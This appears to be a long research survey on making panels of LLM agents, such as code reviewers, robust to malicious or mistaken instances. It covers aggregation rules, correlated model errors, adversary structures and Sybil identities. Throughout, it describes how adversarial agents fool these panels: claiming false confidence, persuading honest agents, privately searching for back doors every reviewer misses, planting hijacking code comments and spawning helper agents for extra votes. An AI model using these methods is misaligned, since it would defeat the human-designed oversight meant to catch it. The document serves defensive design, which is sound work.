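The evidence favours leaving agreement to ordinary code. In the number games, code could do the task the agents found difficult, and the most effective improvement was a sorting program. *Distributed Agent System* (2026) argues more generally that rules kept only in prompts are vague and impossible to verify, so reliable coordination needs a protocol outside the model.

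None of these experiments gave a frontier model an explicit algorithm to execute, and models are improving quickly. A frontier model might follow such an algorithm almost perfectly, but even that may not be reliable enough, because agreement protocols involve many messages. The exchange for four reviewers described earlier takes 36. If a model gets each message right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, about 3.5% of reviews will contain at least one error, or more than 1,000 reviews a day at 30,000 changes a day. Many of these errors would do no harm by themselves, but each could use up the single fault that a group of four can withstand.

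In a safer design, each model examines the change and writes its verdict before it sees the other reviewers' verdicts. A program then signs the verdict, sends it to all the other reviewers, runs the protocol and counts the votes. This prevents the model from omitting its vote or misreading the tally, and a reviewer that won't change its position has only one vote and can't persuade the others.

This design gives up the benefits of discussion, which can be large for weaker models. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* that Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on one set of questions rose from 43% to 79% after it saw other agents' answers and reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, improved only from 62% to 63%.

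A company can let agents discuss a question and have a program decide when the discussion ends. In Aegean, a system built by Ruan and colleagues, the agents reason and revise their answers while a program manages the rounds. Because the majority answer may change between rounds, for example from 17 to 13, the program waits until enough agents have given the same answer for long enough, then cancels any work still in progress. This made Aegean 1.2 to 20 times faster than the alternatives, with accuracy within 2.5% of theirs.

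Aegean would need changes before it could withstand malicious agents. It assumes that a faulty agent simply stops responding, and that an agent that reads other agents' reasoning will produce an answer as good as the best of theirs. Abedini and colleagues' attacker breaks both assumptions because it keeps responding and persuades other agents to abandon correct answers.

Moving agreement into code also makes it depend on that code being correct, and agreement protocols are known to be hard to get right. *The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent with specialised tools designed, programmed and formally checked a new agreement protocol in about 24 hours, for roughly $199. The same tools found four previously unreported safety flaws in existing protocols. When the researchers gave a general-purpose coding agent a similar task without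 those tools, several of the versions it produced stopped working even though most of the machines were still running.

Burgelin and colleagues conclude that human experts remain necessary before, during and after such a search. Their formal checks covered safety but not liveness, the guarantee that the agents of Berdoz and colleagues most often failed to provide. The checks also applied to a model of the protocol, so a company would still have to make sure its program matches that model.

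## Choosing among answers when honest instances differ

Classical replication checks whether outputs are identical, but honest language-model instances word the same finding differently and sometimes reach different conclusions. This check may therefore find no matching answers even when no instance is malicious.

Limiting the answers to "approve" and "reject" removes differences in wording, but honest reviewers can still disagree. Suppose each honest reviewer reaches the right verdict 90% of the time, independently of the others, and two malicious reviewers never vote. The table shows how often the right verdict gets enough votes.

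| Reviewers | Honest reviewers | Quorum | Right verdict reaches the quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 81% |
| 13 | 11 | 8 | 98% |

Seven reviewers is the classical minimum for tolerating two malicious ones, and at that size all five honest reviewers have to be right. A company that uses AI reviewers therefore needs extra reviewers to allow for honest mistakes, though the extras help less if honest reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

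For written answers, such as a description of a bug or a proposed repair, the group needs an *aggregation rule* that turns several answers into one even if no two match. Any such rule relies on an estimate of how good each answer is, and a malicious instance will try to distort that estimate.

### Weighting answers by confidence

CP-WBFT, which Zheng and colleagues published in November 2025, relies on how confident each agent is:

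1. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's confidence is higher than its own.
3. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters matters only if there is a tie.

The simpler way to get the scores is to prompt each agent to state its confidence. The other way is to use a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing) and estimates whether the answer is right. Zheng and colleagues trained this classifier on answers they knew to be right or wrong, and it judged 84–95% of test answers correctly.

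The CP-WBFT paper reports that its method works with six malicious agents out of seven, which it describes as far beyond the classical limit of one third. When every agent could contact every other, the version that reads activations raised average accuracy from 14.3% to 100% on both maths and safety questions.

However, the "malicious" agents were just weaker models. In the tests of stated confidence, GPT-3.5 Turbo played the malicious agents and GPT-4o mini the honest one. In the tests that read activations, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 took those respective roles. Each subject had ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues picked because strong models tended to answer them correctly and weak models did not.

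The weaker models used as "malicious" agents still tried to answer correctly. In one maths test where agents stated their confidence, the seven agents averaged 70% accuracy before they exchanged answers. Even if the honest agent was always right, the six "malicious" ones must have been right about 65% of the time.

Under the usual definition, these agents were honest but mistaken, so the experiment doesn't contradict the one-third bound. Six real saboteurs could all give the same wrong answer with complete confidence, and a recipient unable to check the answer itself couldn't tell them from six honest agents.

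Because CP-WBFT averages confidence, one dishonest agent that claims 100% confidence in a wrong answer beats six honest agents that are 95% confident in the right one. In May 2026, Lee and colleagues tested this weakness with four GPT-5 agents, two GPT-4o agents and one adversary. The adversary repeated stored answers from a weak model and always claimed a confidence of 1.0.

On 30 commonsense questions, with every agent connected to every other, average accuracy under CP-WBFT fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. These averages appear to include the adversary's own wrong answers. The average accuracy of the six honest agents alone fell from about 81% to 17%.

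Stronger models didn't help. Lee and colleagues also grouped four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents with three adversaries and gave them problems from a mathematics competition. The honest agents solved every problem on their own, but CP-WBFT's combined answers were correct for only 10% of the problems.

Reading activations makes it harder to lie about confidence, but only if someone trustworthy runs the adversary's model and takes the readings. A confidently wrong answer may also mislead the classifier. Wang and colleagues found that an attack designed against the version that uses stated confidence also succeeded 83% of the time against the version that reads activations.

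### Letting the recipients judge

Lee and colleagues propose Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which each agent ignores the others' claims about their own reliability. As before, F is the largest number of bad neighbours that any reliable agent may have, counting honest agents that answer wrongly as bad.

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends its answer to its neighbours.
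3. It scores each answer it receives, using its own model.
4. Among the answers that scored lower than its own, it discards the lowest F, or all of them if there are fewer.
5. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, then revises its own answer or keeps it.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds. Lee and colleagues used six.

SAC also requires the network to be *r-robust* with r = F + 1. This means that, for any two non-empty groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group has a member with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. Every agent then has at least F + 1 neighbours, so at least one answer survives the filter. Discarding F messages per agent also can't divide the network into parts that no longer influence one another.

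Seven fully connected agents meet this condition for F = 3. Of any two non-overlapping groups of them, the smaller has at most three members, so each of its members has at least four neighbours outside it. Lee and colleagues show that sparser networks can also satisfy the condition, so each agent has fewer answers to read.

In the commonsense test that CP-WBFT failed, average accuracy under SAC was 69.5% both before and after the exchange. In the competition test with three adversaries, the honest agents' accuracy fell only from 100% to 93%.

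The commonsense result was less stable than it looks. The GPT-5 agents began at 83%, dropped to 67% after the first round, and then fluctuated before returning to 83% in the sixth. They were at 70% after the fifth round, so stopping one round earlier would have shown a loss of 13 percentage points. With only 30 questions, some of this movement may be chance.

SAC's guarantee is also fairly weak. It guarantees only that each answer a reliable agent keeps has a score at least as high as the lowest score that agent gave any reliable agent's answer. The scores are the agent's own opinions, so a persuasive wrong answer can survive. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong. They tested only one kind of adversary, which did not try to impress the agents that scored it.

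SAC's filter relies on the model itself, unlike the filter Anand and Pappas used for numbers. The model has to read every answer to score it, and it scores them all in a single prompt, so a malicious message can influence the model before the filter removes it.

### Panels of judges and outside supervisors

Another option is to separate the agents that answer from those that judge. Jo and Park's *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* presents DecentLLMs, in which workers write answers and evaluators score each answer on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. For each answer, a program combines the evaluators' scores by taking their *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The system selects the answer with the highest combined score.

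A few extreme scores move a geometric median much less than they move an average. In one example, eight honest evaluators gave an answer between 66 and 100 points, and a malicious evaluator gave it 0. The average would have been 79, but the geometric median was 88.

On 100 difficult exam questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times, compared with 64 and 50 for two methods of voting on a leader's proposal. Jo and Park assumed that each voting method would accept a proposal of a particular rank among the workers' answers, rather than running complete versions of the methods, and the gap depends on that assumption.

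The judges were less reliable than the median. In the same example, the winning answer was correct, but a wrong answer scored 83.0, above two correct ones that scored 80.4 and 55.6. Jo and Park then added more malicious evaluators to the eight honest ones. An honest worker's answer still won with six malicious evaluators, but the malicious worker's answer won with seven, even though they were still a minority of the fifteen evaluators.

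A geometric median also can't help when honest evaluators are impressed by a well-written wrong answer, because the scores it combines are all inflated. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the best-informed attacker caused DecentLLMs to give a wrong final answer in 90–94% of tasks. An attacker that knew neither the aggregation rule nor the other agents' answers still succeeded in about half of tasks.

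Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Among Us*, used judges more directly, to remove suspicious models before the group chose an answer. They combined five specialised models with one malicious model in eight ways. They made that model malicious by prompting it, altering its activations, training it on wrong answers, or rewarding it for bad ones. On average, it lowered performance by 7.12% on reasoning and 7.94% on safety.

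Malicious models did the most damage in systems that send each question to a single model, because nobody checks that model's answer. In the worst case, performance fell by 35%. Models made malicious only by a hostile prompt did much less harm than those with altered activations or hostile training, so other experiments that rely on prompts alone may underestimate the danger.

As a defence, Yang and colleagues had the models vote to exclude suspects, or had an outside supervisor score the models and disable the worst. These measures restored 95.31% of the original performance on average, but only about 89% on one safety benchmark. Supervisors did better than votes. However, a supervisor has to be trustworthy and able to recognise a bad answer, so the company depends on it much as it would on a single reviewer.

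### Choosing the answer closest to the others

In SecMAS, which Wang and colleagues published in November 2026, a manager collects the answers and chooses the one most similar to a large share of the others, so no agent has to judge quality. This assumes that honest answers to the same question resemble one another more than they resemble false ones.

To measure this, an embedding model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, which represents its meaning. The *cosine similarity* of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose there are m answers, at most f of them malicious. The score of answer k is

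S(k) = the sum of cos(eₖ, eₗ) over the m − f − 2 answers l most similar to k,

where eₖ is the embedding of answer k. The manager chooses the answer with the highest score.

With ten agents and f = 2, each score is the sum of six similarities. Suppose any two honest answers have a similarity of 0.8, and the two malicious answers are identical but have a similarity of only 0.4 to the honest ones. A malicious answer can count only one other malicious answer, so its other five similarities are to honest answers and it scores 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3.0. An honest answer scores 6 × 0.8 = 4.8.

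The rule comes from Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues introduced in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017). They wanted to protect a model that many computers train together, where each computer proposes an adjustment in the form of a list of numbers. Krum chooses the proposal with the smallest total squared distance to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. If all the lists have length 1, the squared distance between two of them is

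‖u − v‖² = 2(1 − cos(u, v)),

so the smallest total distance corresponds to the largest total similarity. SecMAS is therefore Krum applied to embeddings that have been scaled to length 1.

Wang and colleagues tested it on 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. In each system, a manager divided the task among four specialist groups of ten agents, and two agents in one group were malicious. The attacker had fifteen rounds to refine its answers.

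This attack succeeded in up to 100% of tasks against the other aggregation rules. Even an attacker that knew the rule, the honest answers and the manager's model succeeded against SecMAS in at most 2% of tasks in any subject. Without an attack, SecMAS's answers were about as good as those of the other rules.

The designer still has to choose f. SecMAS became vulnerable when Wang and colleagues set f to 1 with two malicious agents present. Setting f too high did little harm to answer quality, so they suggest f = m/2 − 1, which is 4 for a group of ten agents.

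The tests may have been somewhat easier than real work. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tasks and the reference answers, judged whether the attacks succeeded, and was also one of the six models used to run the agents. Honest answers may differ more when the questions come from people and have no agreed answer.

SecMAS also needs a manager that everyone trusts. Without one, the reviewers would first have to agree on the list of answers, for example through the message exchange of Lamport and colleagues. They could then each apply the rule to the same list.

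### What the theorems guarantee

Wang and colleagues prove two theorems about SecMAS. Both assume that honest answers are close to the right one. For each honest answer, the probability that its similarity to the right answer exceeds 1 − ε must be greater than

1 − exp(−ε²/2σ²),

where a small σ means that honest answers rarely stray far.

The first theorem concerns attackers whose goal is any wrong answer. Its proof can use √(1 − cos) as a distance because that quantity is proportional to the straight-line distance between two embeddings of length 1.

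1. Suppose every honest answer is within a distance √ε of the right answer. Any two honest answers are then within 2√ε of each other, so their similarity exceeds 1 − 4ε.
2. The score of an honest answer leaves out f + 1 of the others. At least one of these is honest, and the answers that count are at least as similar as that one. The score therefore exceeds (m − f − 2)(1 − 4ε).
3. To win, a malicious answer must at least equal this score. At most f − 1 of its neighbours are malicious, and each adds no more than 1. The other m − 2f − 1 or more are honest and must supply the rest, so the malicious answer has to be close to at least one of them.
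4. That honest answer is itself close to the right one. Adding the two distances shows that the winner is within C√ε of the right answer, where

C = 1 + 2√[(m − f − 2)/(m − 2f − 1)].

With a probability greater than 1 − m·exp(−ε²/2σ²), the chosen answer therefore satisfies

cos(chosen answer, right answer) > 1 − C²ε.

For ten agents and f = 2, C is 1 + 2√(6/5) ≈ 3.19 and C² is about 10.2. Suppose a company wants a 95% probability that the chosen answer has a similarity above 0.5 to the right one. It needs 10.2ε = 0.5, so ε is about 0.049. It also needs 10·exp(−ε²/2σ²) to be at most 0.05, so σ can be no more than about 0.015. At least 99.5% of honest answers must therefore have a similarity above 0.95 to the right answer for the company to meet its target of 0.5 for the chosen one.

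The honest answers in the experiments were probably not that close. Wang and colleagues say that the similarities between honest answers and the right answer cluster around a relatively high value. Without an attack, the systems' final answers had an average similarity of roughly 0.76–0.84 to the reference answers. Each final answer combines several subtasks, so these figures are only a rough guide to the similarity of individual agents' answers.

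If honest answers typically had a similarity of 0.8, σ would have to be at least 0.17, more than ten times too large. At that value, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability only that the similarity exceeds −4.6, which is true of any two texts. Cautiously choosing f = 4 weakens the guarantee further, because C² rises to 25.

The second theorem concerns attackers that want one particular wrong answer. Let c be the similarity between that answer and the right one. With the same probability as before,

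cos(chosen answer, attacker's answer) < c + 2C√[ε(1 − c)] − C²ε.

This holds only while C²ε is less than 1 − c, so it offers little protection if the attacker's answer is close to the right one. In the experiments, the attacker's answers had a similarity of about 0.3 to the answers the systems gave without an attack. With c = 0.3 and the same ε of 0.049, the limit is 0.98, so the theorem would allow the manager to choose an answer almost identical to the attacker's.

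SecMAS performed far better than these limits because the limits describe the worst case. The proofs show why the rule is hard to manipulate when honest answers are close together. But when answers vary as much as they did in the experiments, the evidence that SecMAS is secure comes from the attacks Wang and colleagues tried.

### Similar texts that mean different things

A high cosine similarity doesn't show that two answers agree. "This change is safe to release" and "this change is not safe to release" have the same subject and nearly the same words, so an embedding model may place them close together, even though one may be right and the other disastrous for a company. The same can happen with two long reports that differ only in whether a payment limit is $1,000 or $10,000.

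In the earlier example with ten agents, two identical malicious answers would win if their average similarity to the nearest five honest answers were above 0.76. To win, a malicious answer must therefore resemble the honest answers almost as much as they resemble one another. This is good protection if similar answers have similar consequences, but not if changing a single digit can change the outcome.

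Wang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the final answers had the right meaning, so they didn't rely on embeddings alone. But when the attacker wanted a particular answer, it differed substantially from the right one, and when any wrong answer would do, the program guiding the attack gave higher scores to answers further from the truth. The experiments therefore don't show how SecMAS would handle a false answer that is almost identical to the right one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may succeed, particularly when honest answers vary in quality.

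A company can reduce this risk by having each agent put the important parts of its answer in separate fields. For a code review, these might be the verdict, the file, the line number and the type of bug. An ordinary program can then compare the fields exactly and count votes, using embeddings only to choose among explanations from reviewers that gave the same verdict. Similarity is a poor test for a proposed repair, because a back door may take up only one line in a thousand. Running tests on the repaired program would be more informative, though tests can miss back doors too.

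Choosing the most typical answer also causes a problem when no agent is malicious. If nine reviewers find nothing wrong and the tenth finds a back door, the tenth reviewer's report will probably get the lowest score, and SecMAS would discard it. So would most rules that protect a group from a lone liar. For bug reports, checking each finding separately is safer, as the Claude Code team's agents do. One reviewer can then raise a problem that all the others missed, and a malicious reviewer that invents problems wastes the group's time but can't get a bad change approved.

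## Whether the number of malicious instances can be bounded

Most guarantees for joint decisions hold only while at most f instances are malicious. If a company runs ten reviewers and sets f = 3, the proof covers any three malicious reviewers but assumes there is no fourth, so the company has to justify that limit some other way.

Sometimes the bound comes from the theorem itself. An and colleagues put only one malicious agent in each group they tested, because a larger fraction could break the guarantees of Castro and Liskov's protocol. This is a sensible way to test a group under mild conditions, but a real attacker has no reason to stop at the number the protocol can tolerate.

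The theorems cover every set of up to f instances under a single adversary's direction, so those instances may all fail at once and for the same reason. Some writers on AI agents wrongly say that the theorems assume independent faults, meaning that one instance's failure makes another's no more likely. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) makes this claim about classical Byzantine fault tolerance. Their later paper, *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), correctly describes the guarantees as holding without statistical independence.

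Designers usually assume that failures are independent when they choose f, the maximum number of faulty machines a protocol must tolerate. *Coping with Dependent Process Failures*, by Junqueira, Marzullo and Voelker, notes that designers of fault-tolerant protocols usually model failures as independent and equally likely for every machine.

### How a shared flaw changes the odds

Suppose each of ten reviewers has a 5% chance of being malicious, independently of the others. The probability that more than three are malicious is

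Σ C(10, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 4 to 10,

which is about 0.1%. A company might reasonably accept that risk and set f = 3.

Now suppose there is also a 1% chance of a flaw that makes all ten instances malicious, such as a hostile aim in their shared weights. The probability of exceeding f is then at least 1%, ten times the earlier figure. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several components fail because of something they share.

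Each reviewer's total risk in the table is 5% in both cases. In the last column, one percentage point of that risk comes from the shared flaw.

| Reviewers | f | More than f malicious, if independent | More than f malicious, with a 1% shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.38% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.10% | 1.05% |
| 100 | 33 | Less than one in a billion billion | 1.0% |

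Adding reviewers makes the independent risk negligible but leaves the shared risk unchanged. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu) proves a similar result. If copies of one model are numerous enough to complete a quorum, the probability of a bad approval is at least the probability of an event that makes all the copies err together, which running more copies can't reduce.

Testing one reviewer at a time would not reveal the difference between the two columns, since each reviewer is malicious 5% of the time in both.

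The assumption that instances fail independently is even worse for attacks than for accidents. An attacker who finds a code comment that hijacks one copy of a model can expect it to work on many other copies. In code review, the attacker only has to deliver the comment once, because every reviewer reads the same change.

### Counting families instead of instances

A designer can replace the number f with a list of the sets of instances that might be malicious together. Hirt and Maurer studied such lists, called *adversary structures*, in 1997. The classical assumption is the special case in which the list contains every set of up to f instances.

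With an adversary structure, the condition n ≥ 3f + 1 becomes the requirement that no three sets on the list together contain the whole group. If three sets did, three reviewers could each simulate the members of one set and tolerate one liar among them, which is impossible by the ring argument.

Suppose a company uses models from several families, where a family is all the instances that run on one model or its close relatives. If any one family may be entirely malicious, each family is a set on the list. The group then needs at least four families, because with only three, the three sets contain every instance, however many instances each family has. As with the classical bound, three families would be enough in a synchronous network with signatures.

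Four families are still not enough if each instance gets one vote. Suppose the company runs 100 reviewers in families of 70, 10, 10 and 10.

- The usual quorum for 100 reviewers is 67, so the largest family could approve a change on its own.
- To prevent a split when the largest family supports both sides, the quorum must be more than (100 + 70)/2 = 85.
- To reach a decision when the largest family is silent, the quorum can be at most 30.

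No quorum size meets the last two requirements. The company can solve this by giving each family one vote. A family's verdict is the one that more than half of its members support, and the group acts when three of the four families agree. Any two sets of three families share at least two families, and at least one of those is honest. Each member of an honest family votes once, so the family can't have a majority for both verdicts.

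This rule prevents a split even if each of the other families also contains one malicious member. In a family of ten, a majority is six, so any two majorities share at least two members. Since only one member is malicious, at least one of the shared members is honest.

Under the classical formula, tolerating any 70 malicious instances would take 3 × 70 + 1 = 211 instances. The company manages with 100 because it assumes that the 70 can only be the members of one family. Junqueira and Marzullo point out in *Synchronous Consensus for Dependent Process Failures* that taking correlations into account let them solve the agreement problem for some groups where it can't be solved by considering only the number of faults, and could also reduce delays.

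The method relies on a *core*, Junqueira and colleagues' term for a smallest possible set of machines that is reliable as a whole. In this example, two reviewers from different families form a core because at least one must be honest, but seventy reviewers from the same family do not, since they could all be malicious.

The disadvantage of giving each family one vote is that the 70 instances of what may be the best model have no more influence than 10 instances of a weaker one, and a family that splits evenly has no verdict.

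The guarantee also requires the list to be complete. He and Yu note that reviewers may share training data, prompts, document sources, tools or a provider's infrastructure as well as weights. Suppose the four families run on two cloud providers, and either provider might tamper with everything it hosts. A complete list then contains two sets that together include every reviewer, so the guarantee fails. A single system prompt for the whole group has the same effect if an attacker can change it.

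*Semantic Quorum Assurance* describes a system that limits how much of a panel can come from one model family. The system assumes that models from the same family fail together unless there is evidence otherwise. In tests on 500 proposed changes to databases, access rights and other infrastructure, a single agent approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, compared with 0.3% for the panel. These figures exclude ambiguous cases. The panel also weights votes by past reliability and gives some specialists a veto, so its advantage over a single agent doesn't come from diversity alone.

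### How often different models make the same mistakes

Using four families helps only if they fail independently. Software engineers tested a similar idea with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the output is chosen by vote. In 1986, Knight and Leveson showed experimentally that separately written versions can fail together. Teams that don't communicate may still work from the same specification and struggle with the same difficult inputs.

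Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect among language models. They took the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

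| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm (71 models) | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face (349 models) | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Some agreement may also come from questions whose official answer is wrong. The results still contradict the idea that different models err independently. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

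Using models from different companies gave only limited protection against shared errors. On Helm, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on errors about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Agreement was more than 5 points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher. The best models, which a company would most want to use, are therefore especially likely to make the same mistakes.

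Kim and colleagues also found that a model judging another's answers overestimates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. A model reviewing code written by a similar model could have the same weakness.

Results for pairs don't show how often a whole group fails together. Suppose each of three reviewers is wrong about half of all changes, and any two of them are both wrong about a quarter. There are at least two ways in which this could happen:

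| Reviewers who are wrong | Share of changes, first group | Share of changes, second group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0% |
| Exactly one | 0% | 75% |
| Exactly two | 75% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 25% |

Comparing any two reviewers gives the same result in both groups, but all three reviewers are wrong together a quarter of the time in the second group and never in the first.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) therefore measured joint failure directly. Chen gave the same questions to up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and counted the questions that every model got wrong.

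| Task | Models | Questions | All models wrong | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |

From the correlations between pairs of models, Chen calculated that all 67 should fail together on 2.3% of the mathematics questions, less than half the observed rate. The gap grew with the number of models. Chen explains it with a formula much like the earlier calculation for malicious reviewers. Suppose all the models fail on a fraction π of questions, and each fails independently with probability a on the others. For m models, the rate of joint failure is

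π + (1 − π)aᵐ.

Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero, but the rate never falls below π.

The form of the question also mattered. Chen asked 79 graduate-level science questions with and without multiple-choice options. The models all failed on 10 questions (12.7%) without the options, and on none with them. With only a few options, some model in a large pool will usually pick the right one, if only by luck.

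Code review is probably closer to the version without options, even though it offers only two verdicts, because a reviewer has to find a security hole that nobody has pointed out. A reviewer that finds nothing approves the code, so all reviewers that miss the hole give the same wrong verdict, whereas models that fail a mathematics problem may give different wrong answers.

These rates are imprecise because each comes from only 5 to 17 joint failures. The studies also measured unintentional errors, so they don't show how often models from different families would turn malicious together. They do show that a different name and supplier are weak evidence of independence.

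Diversity can also reduce accuracy. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote was 10 percentage points less accurate on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. When the models were about equally accurate, a mixed group did slightly better than repeated answers from the best model. A company that needs four families should therefore look for four of similar quality, which may be difficult if one supplier is well ahead.

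### How honest mistakes complete a quorum

Shared mistakes matter even when no more than f reviewers are malicious. Recall that a group of n = 3f + 1 uses a quorum of 2f + 1. If all f malicious reviewers approve a bad change, they need only

(2f + 1) − f = f + 1

honest reviewers to approve it by mistake. With ten reviewers and f = 3, the quorum is seven, so four mistaken approvals from the seven honest reviewers are enough. He and Yu call this the Honest Quorum Problem. The problem can arise without any malicious reviewers, if 2f + 1 honest ones make the same mistake.

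If each honest reviewer overlooks 10% of back doors, independently of the others, at least four out of seven will miss about 0.27% of back doors. But if 1% of back doors are of a kind that all seven miss, that share is at least 1%.

An attacker can do much better by choosing which change to submit. If it has access to the same models, it can try different back doors in private until it finds one that they all overlook, then submit only that one. The probability that they all miss it is then close to 100%, rather than 1%. He and Yu warn that an adversary that chooses its tasks can invalidate an error rate averaged over ordinary work.

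To account for honest mistakes, He and Yu add two limits to f. Let e be the largest number of honest reviewers that may approve the same bad change, and u the largest number that may fail to support a good one, for example because they reject it or don't reply in time. The quorum q must satisfy three conditions:

- q > f + e, so that malicious and mistaken reviewers together can't approve a bad change;
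- 2q − n > f, so that two conflicting decisions can't both succeed;
- q ≤ n − f − u, so that a good change can still pass.

The second condition doesn't contain e because mistaken reviewers send everyone the same verdict, so they can't split the group. The honest reviewers will therefore all release the same bad change.

With f = 3, e = 4 and u = 1, the smallest group has twelve reviewers and a quorum of eight. Counting the four mistaken reviewers as malicious would be simpler, but it would raise the minimum group size to 3 × (3 + 4) + 1 = 22.

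The saving depends on e staying at 4. If the two additional reviewers have the same blind spot as the others, e rises to 6 and twelve reviewers are no longer enough. For this reason, He and Yu count a different model or prompt as an improvement only if tests show that it lowers e or u.

To be 95% confident that a group approves fewer than 1% of bad changes, a company needs to test it on about 300 bad changes and see none approved. For 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. He and Yu suggest that the results should typically expire after 30 days, and immediately if a model changes. Even while valid, the results cover only the kinds of change that the company thought to test.

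### When several reviewers rely on one source

Reviewers that run on different models can still fail together if they get their information from the same source. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu) describes a system in which an action needs approval from any three of five reviewers. Three of the five read the same monitoring data. If the data are out of date, that one fault can lead all three to approve an action by mistake, which is enough to authorise it.

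He and Yu measure this weakness with κ, the smallest number of faults that could affect enough reviewers to approve an action. A fault may lie in a shared source or in a single reviewer. In the example, κ = 1 despite the five votes. If every reviewer had a separate source, κ would be 3.

Adding reviewers doesn't help if the number of approvals stays the same. With seven reviewers and a threshold of three, the original three can still authorise the action by themselves. The company has to raise the threshold or separate the sources. If it required four approvals from the original five reviewers, the three that share data would need one more, and κ would rise to 2. In general, if m approvals are necessary and no source reaches more than r reviewers,

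κ ≥ m/r, rounded up.

The value of κ depends on how far back the company traces its sources. If two reviewers must both approve and each uses a different monitoring service, the company might conclude that κ = 2. But if both services read from the same database, κ is 1. Discovering another shared source can lower κ but never raise it. He and Yu recommend treating any source of unknown origin as shared.

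They tested the idea in a simulation of three reviewers, two of whom had to approve. A fault made one source of evidence misleading.

| Models | Evidence | Unsafe actions approved when the fault was present |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Shared | 97.3% |
| Different | Shared | 96.8% |
| Same | Separate | 6.7% |
| Different | Separate | 6.7% |

In the simulation, giving reviewers separate evidence reduced bad approvals by more than 90%, while using different models made almost no difference. But the reviewers were simple random processes, not language models, and He and Yu chose their error probabilities. The simulation also left out faults in a model family, so it could not have shown a benefit from using different families. It confirms the arithmetic but doesn't establish how often real models would notice misleading evidence.

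He and Yu also wrote 120 test tasks for real models. In one, an agent proposes to delete a copy of a database. The first monitoring report wrongly shows that nobody is using the copy, while two others correctly show activity. If each member of a group reads a different report and interprets it correctly, the group should reject the deletion by two votes to one.

An adversary structure can account for shared evidence as well as shared models. Each source of evidence adds the set of reviewers that depend on it. If every reviewer depends on the same source, the structure includes the whole group, and no agreement protocol can guarantee a sound decision. In code review, all the reviewers read the submitted change. The company can't give each of them a different change, so it has to limit what text inside the change can make a reviewer do.

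### Extra identities

A good estimate of f can also become outdated, because the number of malicious instances may grow. The simplest way is for one attacker to join the group many times. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), studied this problem in networks where strangers' computers share work. Suppose a system tolerates a fraction φ of malicious identities, but each attacker can present g identities. The system then tolerates only a fraction

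φ/g

of malicious participants. With φ = 1/3 and g = 10, this is one participant in thirty.

A group can try to limit g by making each newcomer prove that it has its own resources, for example by solving a computational puzzle. Douceur shows why this is unlikely to work among strangers:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can present at least ρ identities. The test can't be harder than the weakest participant can manage.
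- If the group doesn't test everyone at the same time, an attacker can reuse one computer to pass the test again and again.
- If newcomers can join when q existing members vouch for them, q malicious members can admit any number of false identities.

Douceur concludes that large systems need a central authority to certify identities. Mukherjee, Schmitt and their co-authors mention one practical form, in which a trusted supplier issues hardware keys that users cannot copy.

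AI instances make the number of malicious participants harder to bound because their operators can start new copies within seconds. Hardware keys would make copying harder, but two keys don't prove that two instances have different owners or run on different models. In an open network of agents, a limit on the number of malicious instances therefore means little unless someone verifies who operates each instance.

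A company that starts all its own reviewers is in a better position, since it can act as the central authority, but it still has to keep the list of voters closed. If a reviewer can launch helper agents and the vote-counting program accepts their verdicts, one malicious reviewer can produce as many votes as it needs.

### Messages that convert their readers

An attacker can also gain votes without adding members if a malicious instance sends messages that turn honest instances malicious. Chu (2026) warns in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that one compromised agent can spread its instructions through a whole network because agents tend to trust messages from their peers.

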